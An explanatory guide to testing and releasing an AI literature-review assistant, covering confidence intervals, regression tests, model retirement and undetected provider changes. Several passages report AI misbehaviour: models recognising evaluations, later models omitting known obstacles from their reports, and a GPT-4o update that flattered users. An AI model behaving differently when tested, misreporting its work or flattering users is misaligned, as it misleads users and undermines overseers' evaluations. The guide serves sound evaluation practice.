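Repeated runs come first because they are the easiest test to arrange. A program can find the differences between runs without reference answers, so the institute can also repeat runs on live reviews. The assistant should run with the settings that staff will use, since a test at temperature zero may make it look more consistent than it will be in practice. The repeats should use relevant abstracts, because nobody normally reads what the assistant excludes, and a wrongly excluded abstract would probably go unnoticed.

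It is better to start with three runs per abstract than five, because the same number of runs then covers more abstracts. With 300 runs, the institute can test 100 abstracts three times each, or 60 abstracts five times each. An abstract that the assistant wrongly excludes on 20% of runs has a 48% chance of producing a disagreement within three runs and a 67% chance within five. If one abstract in ten has this error rate, the institute can expect to find about 4.8 of them with three runs each and about 4.0 with five. It can then run the abstracts that produced disagreements more often. How precisely such small samples measure an error rate is a separate question that matters when the institute decides on release.

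The institute should base its rewordings on the different ways its staff write requests. One version might be a colleague's hurried note and the other a formal paragraph, and a reviewer should confirm that both set the same criteria. Repeated runs with the same wording show how much change to expect by chance. If two such runs typically disagree on 3 of the 100 abstracts, and a reworded run disagrees with an unchanged one on 11, the wording probably accounts for about 8 of those disagreements. The institute could then give staff a fixed form for entering criteria, which would remove much of that variation without requiring a better model.

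The scans test the weakness in visual perception directly. Because each paper appears in both forms, a difference in accuracy can't come from the choice of papers.

With only 40 runs for tool failures, the institute should cause a failure on every run instead of at random. It should start with failures that can produce a plausible output: a converter that returns only the first half of a paper or a blank page, a search that fails but appears to have found nothing, and a timeout halfway through a task. When the assistant receives half a paper, it should warn that the text is incomplete. Answering "not reported" would be wrong, because the missing half may contain the value. If the assistant gives that answer, more runs won't help much, but a program that compares the PDF's page count with the number of pages that reached the model would catch the fault every time.

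## Deciding whether the results justify release

Small tests can expose faults, but they measure error rates only roughly. Before release, somebody has to judge whether a score provides enough evidence that the system will meet its requirement on papers it has not yet processed.

### Sampling error and confidence intervals

The institute in the invented example has enlarged its test set to 300 relevant abstracts. The review assistant finds 291 of them, or 97%, which is above the required 95%. But these 300 are a random sample of all the relevant abstracts the institute's searches might return, and another sample would have contained a few more or a few fewer difficult ones. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. An assistant whose true rate is just under 95% would miss 15 of 300 on average, but in about 6.5% of samples it would miss nine or fewer.

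The standard error measures its typical size. For a share p measured on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.97 × 0.03/300), or about one percentage point. Much of the current advice on using it for language models goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller complained that evaluators mostly reported scores without margins of error and ignored methods that are routine in other sciences. Miller's 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For the invented assistant, it runs from 95.1% to 98.9%, so its lower end is just above the requirement.

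That formula is unreliable here, because it assumes that scores scatter evenly around the true rate. Near 100% they don't, since a score has much more room to fall than to rise. The Wilson interval deals with this by including every true rate whose own standard error puts the observed score within 1.96 standard errors of it. With z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

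For 291 of 300, this gives 94.4% to 98.4%. The institute has therefore not established that the assistant finds 95% of relevant abstracts, though it hasn't shown that the assistant falls short either. (The 95% in "95% confidence interval" has nothing to do with the institute's requirement. It means that if the institute calculated such intervals for many tests, about 95% of them would contain the true rate.)

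If the assistant finds 582 of 600, the score is again 97%, but the interval is 95.3% to 98.1% and the requirement is established. Even so, 600 abstracts may be too few to plan on. Suppose the assistant's true rate really is 97%:

| Relevant abstracts tested | Most misses that still establish 95% | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 | 32% |
| 600 | 19 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 36 | 88% |

In every row, an assistant with a true rate just under 95% has about a 2% chance of passing. With 300 abstracts, a poor assistant will seldom pass, but a good one will fail two times out of three.

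The institute should choose the number of abstracts before it starts. If it keeps adding batches and stops the first time the whole interval is above 95%, each added batch gives a poor tool another chance to pass by luck.

### No failures in 300 trials

Some errors are too serious to accept at a rate of one in twenty. Suppose the invented assistant extracts one effect estimate from each of 300 papers and never reverses a sign. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). With 300 trials, a failure rate of up to about 1% is still consistent with the result. If the institute extracts 5,000 estimates a year, as many as 50 could have the wrong sign.

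To bring the limit down to one in a thousand, the institute would need 3,000 estimates without a failure, which would take experts 150 hours to mark at three minutes each. Preventing failures can take less work. When a PDF converter drops minus signs, it often leaves the ends of a confidence interval in the wrong order, and a program can check for that in every paper.

AI companies run far larger tests and still have this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on how it tested that model, warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

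### Related tasks and repeated runs

These calculations assume that tasks are independent, which is often false. Suppose the institute tests extraction on 500 effect estimates, ten from each of 50 papers, and 15 (3%) are wrong. The limit is 1% after a person checks the values, so if that person catches four out of five errors, the assistant's own error rate must be below 5%. Treating the 500 values as independent gives a Wilson interval of 1.8% to 4.9%, which just meets that requirement.

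If the 15 errors come from 15 different papers, that interval is fair. But if they come from three badly scanned papers with five errors each, the institute has seen three failures in 50 papers, and a different sample of papers could easily have included one or six.

Clustered standard errors, which Miller takes from the social sciences, allow for this. For each value, the evaluator calculates its deviation from the average, which is 0.97 for a wrong value and −0.03 for a right one. The evaluator adds up the deviations within each paper, squares each paper's total, and adds the squares:

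clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared totals) / number of values

A paper with five errors has a total of 5 × 0.97 − 5 × 0.03, or 4.7, and a paper without errors has a total of −0.3. The squares of these totals add up to 3 × 4.7² + 47 × 0.3², or 70.5, so the standard error is √70.5/500, or 1.7 points. The simple formula gives 0.76 points, so the 500 values provide only about as much precision as 100 unrelated ones. With the larger standard error, the true error rate could be above 6%, and the institute can no longer count on the checker to keep the result within the limit.

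Miller found differences of this size in real data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. The ratio was 1.9 for a set of school maths problems translated into many languages, and only 1.1 for another reading test. Miller concludes that the margins Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

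The same adjustment applies to the rule of three. If errors affect all the values from a paper together, 400 correct values from 40 papers count as 40 trials, and as many as 7.5% of papers could still contain errors.

Abstracts can cluster too, because those from one review share inclusion criteria. The invented institute's 600 relevant abstracts come from six finished reviews. If the 18 misses are spread evenly over the six reviews, it is reasonable to treat the abstracts as independent. If 13 of the 18 are in one review, the assistant probably misapplied that review's criteria, and the institute can't estimate how often this would happen on a new topic. Six clusters are also too few for a reliable clustered standard error, so 30 abstracts from each of 20 reviews would be better evidence than 100 from each of six.

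Repeated runs on the same abstracts can make a test look bigger than it is. If the institute runs its 300 abstracts five times and pools the 1,500 results, a score of 97% appears to have an interval of 96.0% to 97.8%, comfortably above the requirement. But if all five runs gave the same answers, the last four added no information about how the assistant would handle other abstracts. Miller recommends averaging the runs for each task and calculating the standard error from those averages. Repeats then help a little, by removing some of the randomness in each answer. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%, two runs cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one run, and four runs cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, whereas adding new abstracts can keep reducing it.

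Lowering the temperature does not reliably reduce the total variation in scores. Miller works through a true/false test in which setting the temperature to zero removes all variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, so the total is no smaller than for a single run at the normal setting.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) recommends making the statistical assumptions behind an evaluation explicit. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A research institute almost always wants to know generalised accuracy, because it already has the answers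 to its test questions.

Keller and colleagues analyse benchmark results with generalised linear mixed models, regressions that give each question a difficulty and each language model an ability. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, this produced narrower intervals than simple averages did. The method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but their answers to the same question varied less on the table problems. However, the method needs more assumptions, and an institute that tests one or two systems has much less data for estimating each question's difficulty. Clustered standard errors are enough for most such tests.

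### Four possible decisions

Whoever decides can release the system, release it only for some tasks, release it with mandatory human checks, or refuse to release it. The decision can differ from task to task.

In the invented example, the assistant found 582 of 600 relevant abstracts, and the misses were spread evenly over the reviews. It passes about 150 of every 1,000 abstracts, below the limit of 200. The institute can therefore release it for screening. For extracting effect estimates, a 3% error rate is acceptable only if a person checks every value, so the release has to include that check. Ideally, the software keeps each value out of the dataset until somebody has confirmed it, because voluntary checks tend to lapse when a deadline approaches.

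If all the errors had come from scanned papers, the institute could have released extraction for other papers and given the scans to a person. This would have been safe only if it had already planned to report scans separately. People can find something in common in almost any set of errors if they look long enough, so a division chosen after seeing the errors needs a fresh sample to confirm it. Small groups also give imprecise results. If the test includes 60 relevant abstracts about children and the assistant finds 58, the interval runs from 88.6% to 99.1%, which is too wide to justify a separate decision on reviews about children.

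After an inconclusive result, such as 291 of 300, the institute could test more abstracts or use the assistant as a second screener. In the second case, a person would also read every abstract, and the institute would drop an abstract only if both the person and the assistant excluded it. Even if the assistant misses 5.6% of relevant abstracts, the worst case in its interval, the person needs to find only one in nine of those to reduce the loss to 5%. The institute would still save the work of the second person who would normally screen.

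Refusing release also has a downside, because somebody will do the work another way. In the evaluation of otto-SR described earlier, pairs of people found 81.7% of the relevant studies. An institute that turns down a tool that finds 94% and goes back to a process that finds 82% has made its reviews worse. This is a reason to measure the existing process before setting the requirement, but not to relax the requirement once the results are in. Anyone who refuses release should state what would change the decision, such as a converter that can handle scans.

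### Who decides, and what to record

The system's owner, who in the invented example is the head of the reviews team, should decide whether to release it. Its builders should not, because they have spent months on it and know its successes best. Somebody who did not build the system should run the final test and report the results. The tester does not have to say whether the results are good enough, because accepting the remaining risk is a judgement about the work that a tester can't make for the owner. If the owner's own team built the system, a more senior person should decide instead. US federal agencies must separate these roles similarly for high-impact AI.

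The record of the decision can fit on one page. For the invented assistant, it might contain:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Pinned model version, date of the instructions, settings, version of the PDF converter |
| Permitted use | Screening and extraction for English-language papers in clinical psychology |
| Requirements, with the date they were fixed | Finds 95% of relevant abstracts; at most 1% of effect estimates wrong after checking |
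| Screening result | 582 of 600, from six reviews; 95.3% to 98.1% |
| Extraction result | 15 of 500 effect estimates wrong, in 15 of 50 papers; 1.8% to 4.9% before checking |
| Not tested | Other fields and languages; criteria in each reviewer's own wording |
| Decision | Release for screening; release for extraction if a person checks every effect estimate |
| Signed by | Head of the reviews team, after a report from a tester who did not build the system |
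| Expires | After a year, or when the model, instructions, settings or converter change |

The entry on what nobody tested is the easiest to leave out, but it is often the most useful later, when somebody asks whether the assistant is suitable for a new task. The expiry matters because the evidence applies only to one version, and a new version needs to be compared with the old one before replacing it.

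Test results can turn out to be wrong, so the record needs dated corrections. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, 2026, includes a change log. On September 22, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the earlier evaluation with the wrong configuration. An institute that overwrites the old figure loses the evidence behind the original decision.

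### What a good result cannot show

A confidence interval accounts only for the chance involved in sampling tasks from one pool, not for the possibility that staff will bring tasks from another. After release, somebody will paste in a conference poster, ask the invented assistant whether a trial was well conducted, or screen abstracts in economics. A larger test set drawn from the same six reviews would give a narrower interval but still contain none of these tasks.

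Another limit is that models may recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

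Test results may be a poor guide to how a model will behave in use if it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI accepts that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance by not deceiving users. The evidence is much more about conduct than accuracy, so it gives little reason to think that a model that reads a sample size correctly in a test would misread it in use.

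A research institute should still take the finding seriously when it tests whether the assistant reports that a file failed to open or quietly works around the problem, because this is a question of conduct. Mowshowitz also relays that OpenAI's November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. If an institute tests for this with an obviously artificial task, a good result may not carry over to ordinary work.

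### Tests drawn from real use

Developers have responded by making tests out of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method. The company takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response. A grader then checks for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit searches for new kinds. After release, the company can compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with those it observes.

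*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper on the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports how well a model can tell evaluations from real use. The team gave GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tasks and asked it to classify each as one or the other. It labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of the records in each of six groups of conventional tests, covering mathematics, programming and alignment. The model's written reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled were from people doing schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities.

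It is less clear how far the method carries over to a research tool. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, and a tool that extracts figures from PDFs depends on attachments. They also regenerated only one response per conversation, so the method misses problems that build up over several exchanges.

Tools are harder still to replay, because web pages and files change and an untested model with access to live tools could do damage. For coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. When a third model tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones, it initially mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to outside services, and the figure rose to 49.5%, about what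 guessing would give.

Even a large sample can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers therefore also collect real conversations that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI uses such a collection to test GPT-6 Astra and warns that the error rates on it are not representative of average use. An institute that mixes the two kinds of sample will get an error rate that describes neither average use nor performance on the difficult conversations.

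GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes another approach, in which a NIST programme tests the model, tries to misuse it, and also runs field tests with human users, partly to find effects that nobody had anticipated.

An institute can do a modest version of both. Before the first release it has no record of use to replay, so it can run the invented assistant alongside a live review. Staff work as usual while the assistant processes the same abstracts and papers, and nobody uses its output until the review is finished. The staff's decisions then supply draft reference answers, which cannot have been in the model's training data because the review is unpublished. The experts settle the cases where the staff and the assistant disagree, and check a random sample of those where they agree.

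During a first trial with a few users, the software can also save each request exactly as written, along with the file, if staff know about this and the data rules allow it. A random sample of those requests becomes the next test set. The institute should replay them with the original file names, spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences, because tidying them up would restore the artificial format that made the conventional tests recognizable as tests.

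## Testing every change and releasing it in stages

The evidence for releasing a system applies only to the version tested, and that version rarely lasts long. After a change, an organisation runs a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. It compares the new results with those from release, which serve as the baseline.

### What can change

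In the invented review assistant, a change to any of six parts can alter the output:

| Part | Example of a change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider retires the pinned version | All |
| Instructions | A reviewer rewords the definition of "relevant" | Screening, plus a small sample of extractions |
| Settings | Somebody lowers the reasoning level to save money | All |
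| Search index | The database adds a collection of preprints | Screening, on new search results |
| Tools | A new PDF converter replaces the old one | Extraction, especially from scans and long tables |
| Surrounding software | An update changes what the software keeps between requests | Whole tasks from start to finish, including long sessions |

Providers force some of these changes on their customers. The latest version of Anthropic's programming interface, dated October 21, 2026, rejects any request that sets a temperature, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A group whose protocol specifies temperature zero will have to amend the protocol when it upgrades. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its store of reusable instructions and its evaluations dashboard, which customers might have used for this work. An institute should therefore keep its instructions,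 test tasks and results in its own files.

A team should also make one change at a time where it can. If one person rewords the instructions and another refreshes the search index in the same week, and screening then gets worse, nobody can tell which change to undo.

### What a pinned version guarantees

Pinning a model version does not freeze all the software that affects its output. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the parameters and configuration behind a model's name never change, but the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and picks the tokens can change, which occasionally changes the output slightly.

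A model's name alone doesn't show whether the version is pinned, so an institute has to look up what each provider's names mean. Claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date but refers to one fixed version, whereas the older undated name claude-sonnet-4-5 pointed to the most recent dated release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single undated name as the only version customers can lock in. Google moved gemini-flash-latest to a different model in January 2026 and again in May.

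Providers also retire versions quickly. The table adds the terms for Google's cloud platform, as they stood in May 2026, because they differ from those for its Gemini programming interface:

| Provider | Notice before retirement | Example of a version's life | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14 months | Fail |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised versions; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 16 months | Fail |
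| Google, Gemini interface | Varies; 11 days for one preview model | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 8 weeks | A newer model answers some of them |
| Google, cloud platform | Google announces the date after the next stable version is out | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 16 months | Typically fail |

The stated minimums are not fully dependable. In October 2026, OpenAI gave customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months' notice.

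The last column of the table matters most for research. When requests fail, work stops until somebody chooses and tests a replacement. But since October 8, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, adds that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro also go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1. A review can then continue with a model that nobody at the institute has tested, even though the institute named an exact version. If the provider's response includes the name of the model that answered, the institute's software should save that name and stop if it is not the expected model.

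### When the version behind a published result is gone

The hypothetical institute takes four months to complete a review, and a journal may take many more to publish it. Model versions last little more than a year, so the one used for a published review will often be unavailable by the time somebody questions the result. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a dated version of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour would not change after researchers had published results.

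When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the group should run the old version and its likely replacement on the same abstracts and papers from the published review before the retirement date, and keep both sets of outputs. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a different result comes from the new model or from something else, such as a corrected paper. OpenAI also advises customers to run representative requests through both models before switching.

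After a model is retired, the group can still share its saved outputs and check whether the replacement model leads to the same finding, even if it selects slightly different studies. The group should report this check as a new analysis with a different tool, not as a repeat of the original.

A group may be able to get the old model back, but it can't plan on it. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for continued access to a model after its shutdown. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the parameters of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them, but it does not promise access.

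Open-weight models, whose developers release the parameters, avoid the problem of retirement because the group can keep the file. Others can download the same file and check that it is identical, though their outputs will still depend on their software and hardware. A group that runs the model through somebody else's endpoint may lose that access, but it can then run the file elsewhere.

The choice depends on how long the results have to stay comparable. For a single review, saved outputs are usually enough, so the group can choose the most accurate model. For a database extended every year with the same method, an open-weight model may be better even if it is slightly less accurate, because the group can keep using the same version. If the model changed, an apparent trend in the data might only reflect that change.

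### A paired test of two versions

The invented institute has to replace its pinned version, so it runs the new one on the same 600 relevant abstracts that it used before release:

| | New version finds | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version finds | 567 | 15 | 582 |
| Old version misses | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Total | 572 | 28 | 600 |

The finding rate falls from 97.0% for the old version to 95.3% for the new one. Taken separately, the two rates don't look very different, and their confidence intervals overlap (95.3% to 98.1% for the old and 93.3% to 96.8% for the new). A standard test that treats them as results from two unrelated samples gives a p-value of 0.13. If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur in about 13% of such comparisons.

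That test allows for the possibility that one version happened to get harder abstracts. But both versions had the same abstracts, so a paired test can rule this out. It sets aside the 580 abstracts on which the versions agree and looks only at the 20 on which they differ. If the versions were equally good, each of the 20 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of 20 tosses, and 21,700 of them have five heads or fewer. Counting splits that are at least this uneven in either direction gives

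p = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 = 0.04

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 1.1 percentage points to 0.74, so the paired test detects a fall that is uncertain from the separate averages alone.

The institute should not adopt the new version as it is. It is probably worse than the old one, and its 28 misses exceed the 19 that the original release standard allows.

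Random variation between runs would also produce disagreements, but about equally in both directions, so it doesn't easily explain a split of 15 to 5. Clustering is a more serious concern, because the p-value overstates the evidence if 11 of the 15 lost abstracts are about trials in teenagers. Somebody should read all 15 in any case, because a clearer instruction about teenagers might recover most of them. The institute would then test the new instruction with the new model, on abstracts that played no part in writing it.

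A high p-value doesn't prove that a new version is as good as the old one. If the new version had lost nine abstracts and gained five, the p-value would be 0.42, but its true finding rate could still be up to 1.9 points lower. The institute should decide before the test how large a drop in the finding rate it would accept, then check that the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing every update on a lasting set of tasks and on a fresh set, since new work may differ from old. They also suggest measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from answering to passing the request to a person. For the invented assistant's relevant abstracts, that share is 20 of 600, or 3.3%. The measure helps people find the requests to inspect, but it doesn't distinguish improvements from losses. It would also miss an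 extracted sample size that changed from 204 to 240, because the assistant gave an answer both times. The paper is conceptual and does not test the measure on a real system.

### Release gates and daily reruns

An organisation can make such tests a condition of adopting any new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down what the model must do, group their test tasks by the kind of risk, and block an update if any group falls short. For an assistant that writes code, for example, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all structured data must have a valid format, and no code may violate security rules. Checking each group separately prevents better database code from hiding a security problem.

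Their small trial, published in April 2026, compared seven Claude models on 25 requests, running each request three to five times by hand through a web page. Code for databases and logins stayed mostly stable across models, but structured output varied more. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answer in extra data. Either change could stop a program that reads the output, so the trial gives some support to grouping tests by risk. It did not estimate how many faults tests grouped this way would catch.

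Chishti and colleagues also saw a database function pass every test one day and fail one the next, and they suggest that the provider had changed something. With so few runs and no control over settings, ordinary variation explains the result at least as well. If a provider does change something without telling customers, a gate can't block the change, because customers have no new version to reject.

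Some organisations therefore repeat their tests even when they have changed nothing. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes how Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service chatbots, reran the full test set of 35 chatbots every day for three weeks. Each chatbot had an average of 52 tests. In each test, a program played through a scripted conversation, supplied prepared tool responses, and had GPT-4.1 judge the result. Of the 735 daily runs, 728 found no failures. The other seven found failures in four chatbots, which the company repaired within a day by having a model edit their instructions.

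The company's study, published in May 2026, calls this 99% production reliability. However, that figure is the share of test runs without a failure, and is weak evidence of how many customers got correct help. Chaitanya and Gundakaram attribute the failures to changes in the model's behaviour, but chance could also explain them. The company ran about 38,000 individual tests. If each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing at random, seven or eight daily runs would have included a failure even if nothing had changed.

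It is better to rerun a failed test several times before repairing anything, because an unnecessary repair can do harm. In Yellow.ai's early experiments, a model rewrote the whole set of instructions after each failure, which often fixed the failing tests but broke others that had been passing. The company got better results by letting the model edit only the part responsible for the failure, and it still reran every test afterwards.

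### Silent runs, stages and rollback

A new version that passes its regression test may still have trouble with current work. A silent parallel run, like the one described earlier for a first release, tests it on live requests while staff keep using the old version. This can expose crashes, slow responses, files the new version can't open, and disagreements between the two versions on topics missing from the test set. Experts mainly need to read the disagreements, since a paired comparison depends only on those. If the invented institute screens 4,000 abstracts during the run and the versions disagree on 120, one person can read all 120 in about two hours. Errors that both versions make will stay hidden, as will problems that depend on how people react to the output.

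A staged release can show how users react to a new version. The hypothetical institute gives the version to a few users first and widens its use only if results remain good. One team might find, for example, that reviewers are tempted to skip the original papers because the new summaries are more polished. The institute should use only one version for each review, so that the criteria are applied consistently and the methods section can name a single version. It also needs extra checks during this stage, because users could go a month without complaining even if the model were wrongly excluding abstracts.

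The observation period at each stage should depend on the number of tasks as well as the number of days. A fault that affects one paper in 200 has a 39% chance of occurring at least once in the first 100 papers and a 95% chance in the first 600, and somebody still has to notice it. Other faults depend on time, such as one that appears only when a user returns to a session after a long break.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. It requires the old instructions, settings and software as well as the old model, so the institute should keep them together and practise the switch. It should also decide in advance which results would trigger a rollback and who can order it. Rollback prevents new errors, but the values the faulty version already put into datasets stay there until somebody corrects them.

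Rollback is also impossible once the provider has retired the old version. Suppose the invented institute starts work when it receives 60 days' notice of the retirement. Two weeks of regression testing, two weeks of silent running and four weeks of staged release would leave it four days to return to the old version if needed. It would do better to start testing when a likely replacement comes out.

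### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: one to a setting, one to the surrounding software and one to the instructions. The models and the endpoint through which customers call them directly had not changed. The problems could therefore have affected a scientist who wrote analysis code in Claude Code, but not a colleague who sent requests to the same model through the endpoint.

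On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Users could raise the setting again, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the option more visible. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

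The second change, on March 26, was meant to speed up resuming a session after more than an hour's break. When a user came back, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn as well. The model kept working but increasingly lacked the record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers reach their usage limits faster.

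The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for a long time, so a test that starts a new session for each task can easily miss it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

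On April 16, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

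A small test set would easily miss a three-point drop in score. Such a drop occurs if, out of all the tasks, 5% are solved only by the old version and 2% only by the new one. An institute would need about 600 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a paired test. It would also need the right kinds of tasks, since simple questions won't reveal a drop that affects only complicated coding.

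The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems. Comparing the dates of the complaints with a dated list of changes would help in a case like this.

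Anthropic will now run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public version. Changes that might reduce intelligence will go through an observation period and a gradual release. Anthropic is also improving its code-review tool, which it later tried on the faulty changes. These measures match the faults well, except that the first change was a judgement call that more testing might not have prevented.

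Some users doubted parts of this account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes one who suspected that the second change was really meant to save money. Another objected that Anthropic had changed the instructions after publishing benchmark results obtained with older ones. A third reported that the brevity instructions were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them. InfoQ also describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. The audit can't confirm the causes, but it shows that customers who keep their own records can measure a decline.

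### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Staged testing can also fail when it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on most of the company's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

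OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, then started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The problem appears to have come from combining changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This is a good reason to test the final combination even after testing each change separately.

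The small trial could not have corrected this mistake, because it relied on a similar measure of approval. OpenAI has since said it will give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, and block a release over problems with behaviour or reliability even when the evidence is only qualitative.

A research institute could make the same mistake by asking staff which version they prefer. Reviewers might well prefer a version of the invented assistant that agrees with their hypothesis or gives them fewer abstracts to read, even if it misses more studies. If an experienced reviewer says that a new version seems wrong, the institute should delay the release long enough to find out why. It can ask the reviewer for examples, collect similar cases, and have someone compare the two versions' outputs without knowing which version produced which.

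## Detecting changes the provider has not announced

An organisation runs a regression test when it knows that something has changed. When a provider changes a hosted model without telling anyone, customers have to detect the change themselves. Some methods for doing this cost less than a dollar a year, but they detect only that the outputs differ, not whether the difference matters for the work.

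### How a model changes under the same name

Providers can save money by quantizing models, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This reduces memory use, but rounding the parameters shifts the model's scores slightly. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked what seven hosting companies disclose and found that only Together AI stated each model's precision.

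New serving software can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, which occasionally changes the token the model picks. It can also contain faults, like those that degraded some of Anthropic's models in August 2025. Different hardware has similar effects. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, in December 2025, and that Parasail confirmed it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

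A provider can also alter the hidden instructions its software adds to each request. In 2025, the version of xAI's model Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions three times. The company blamed rogue employees and a bad update. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites these incidents as a reason to monitor endpoints.

Customers can't easily rule out unannounced changes. An institute can save the model name returned with each response, but that name is only what the provider states. Abraham and Bucknall found no way to verify, at any of nine model developers, that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation. Replicate, a hosting company, comes closest to allowing this check because it identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents. A customer who records the code can later confirm that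 the files are identical.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

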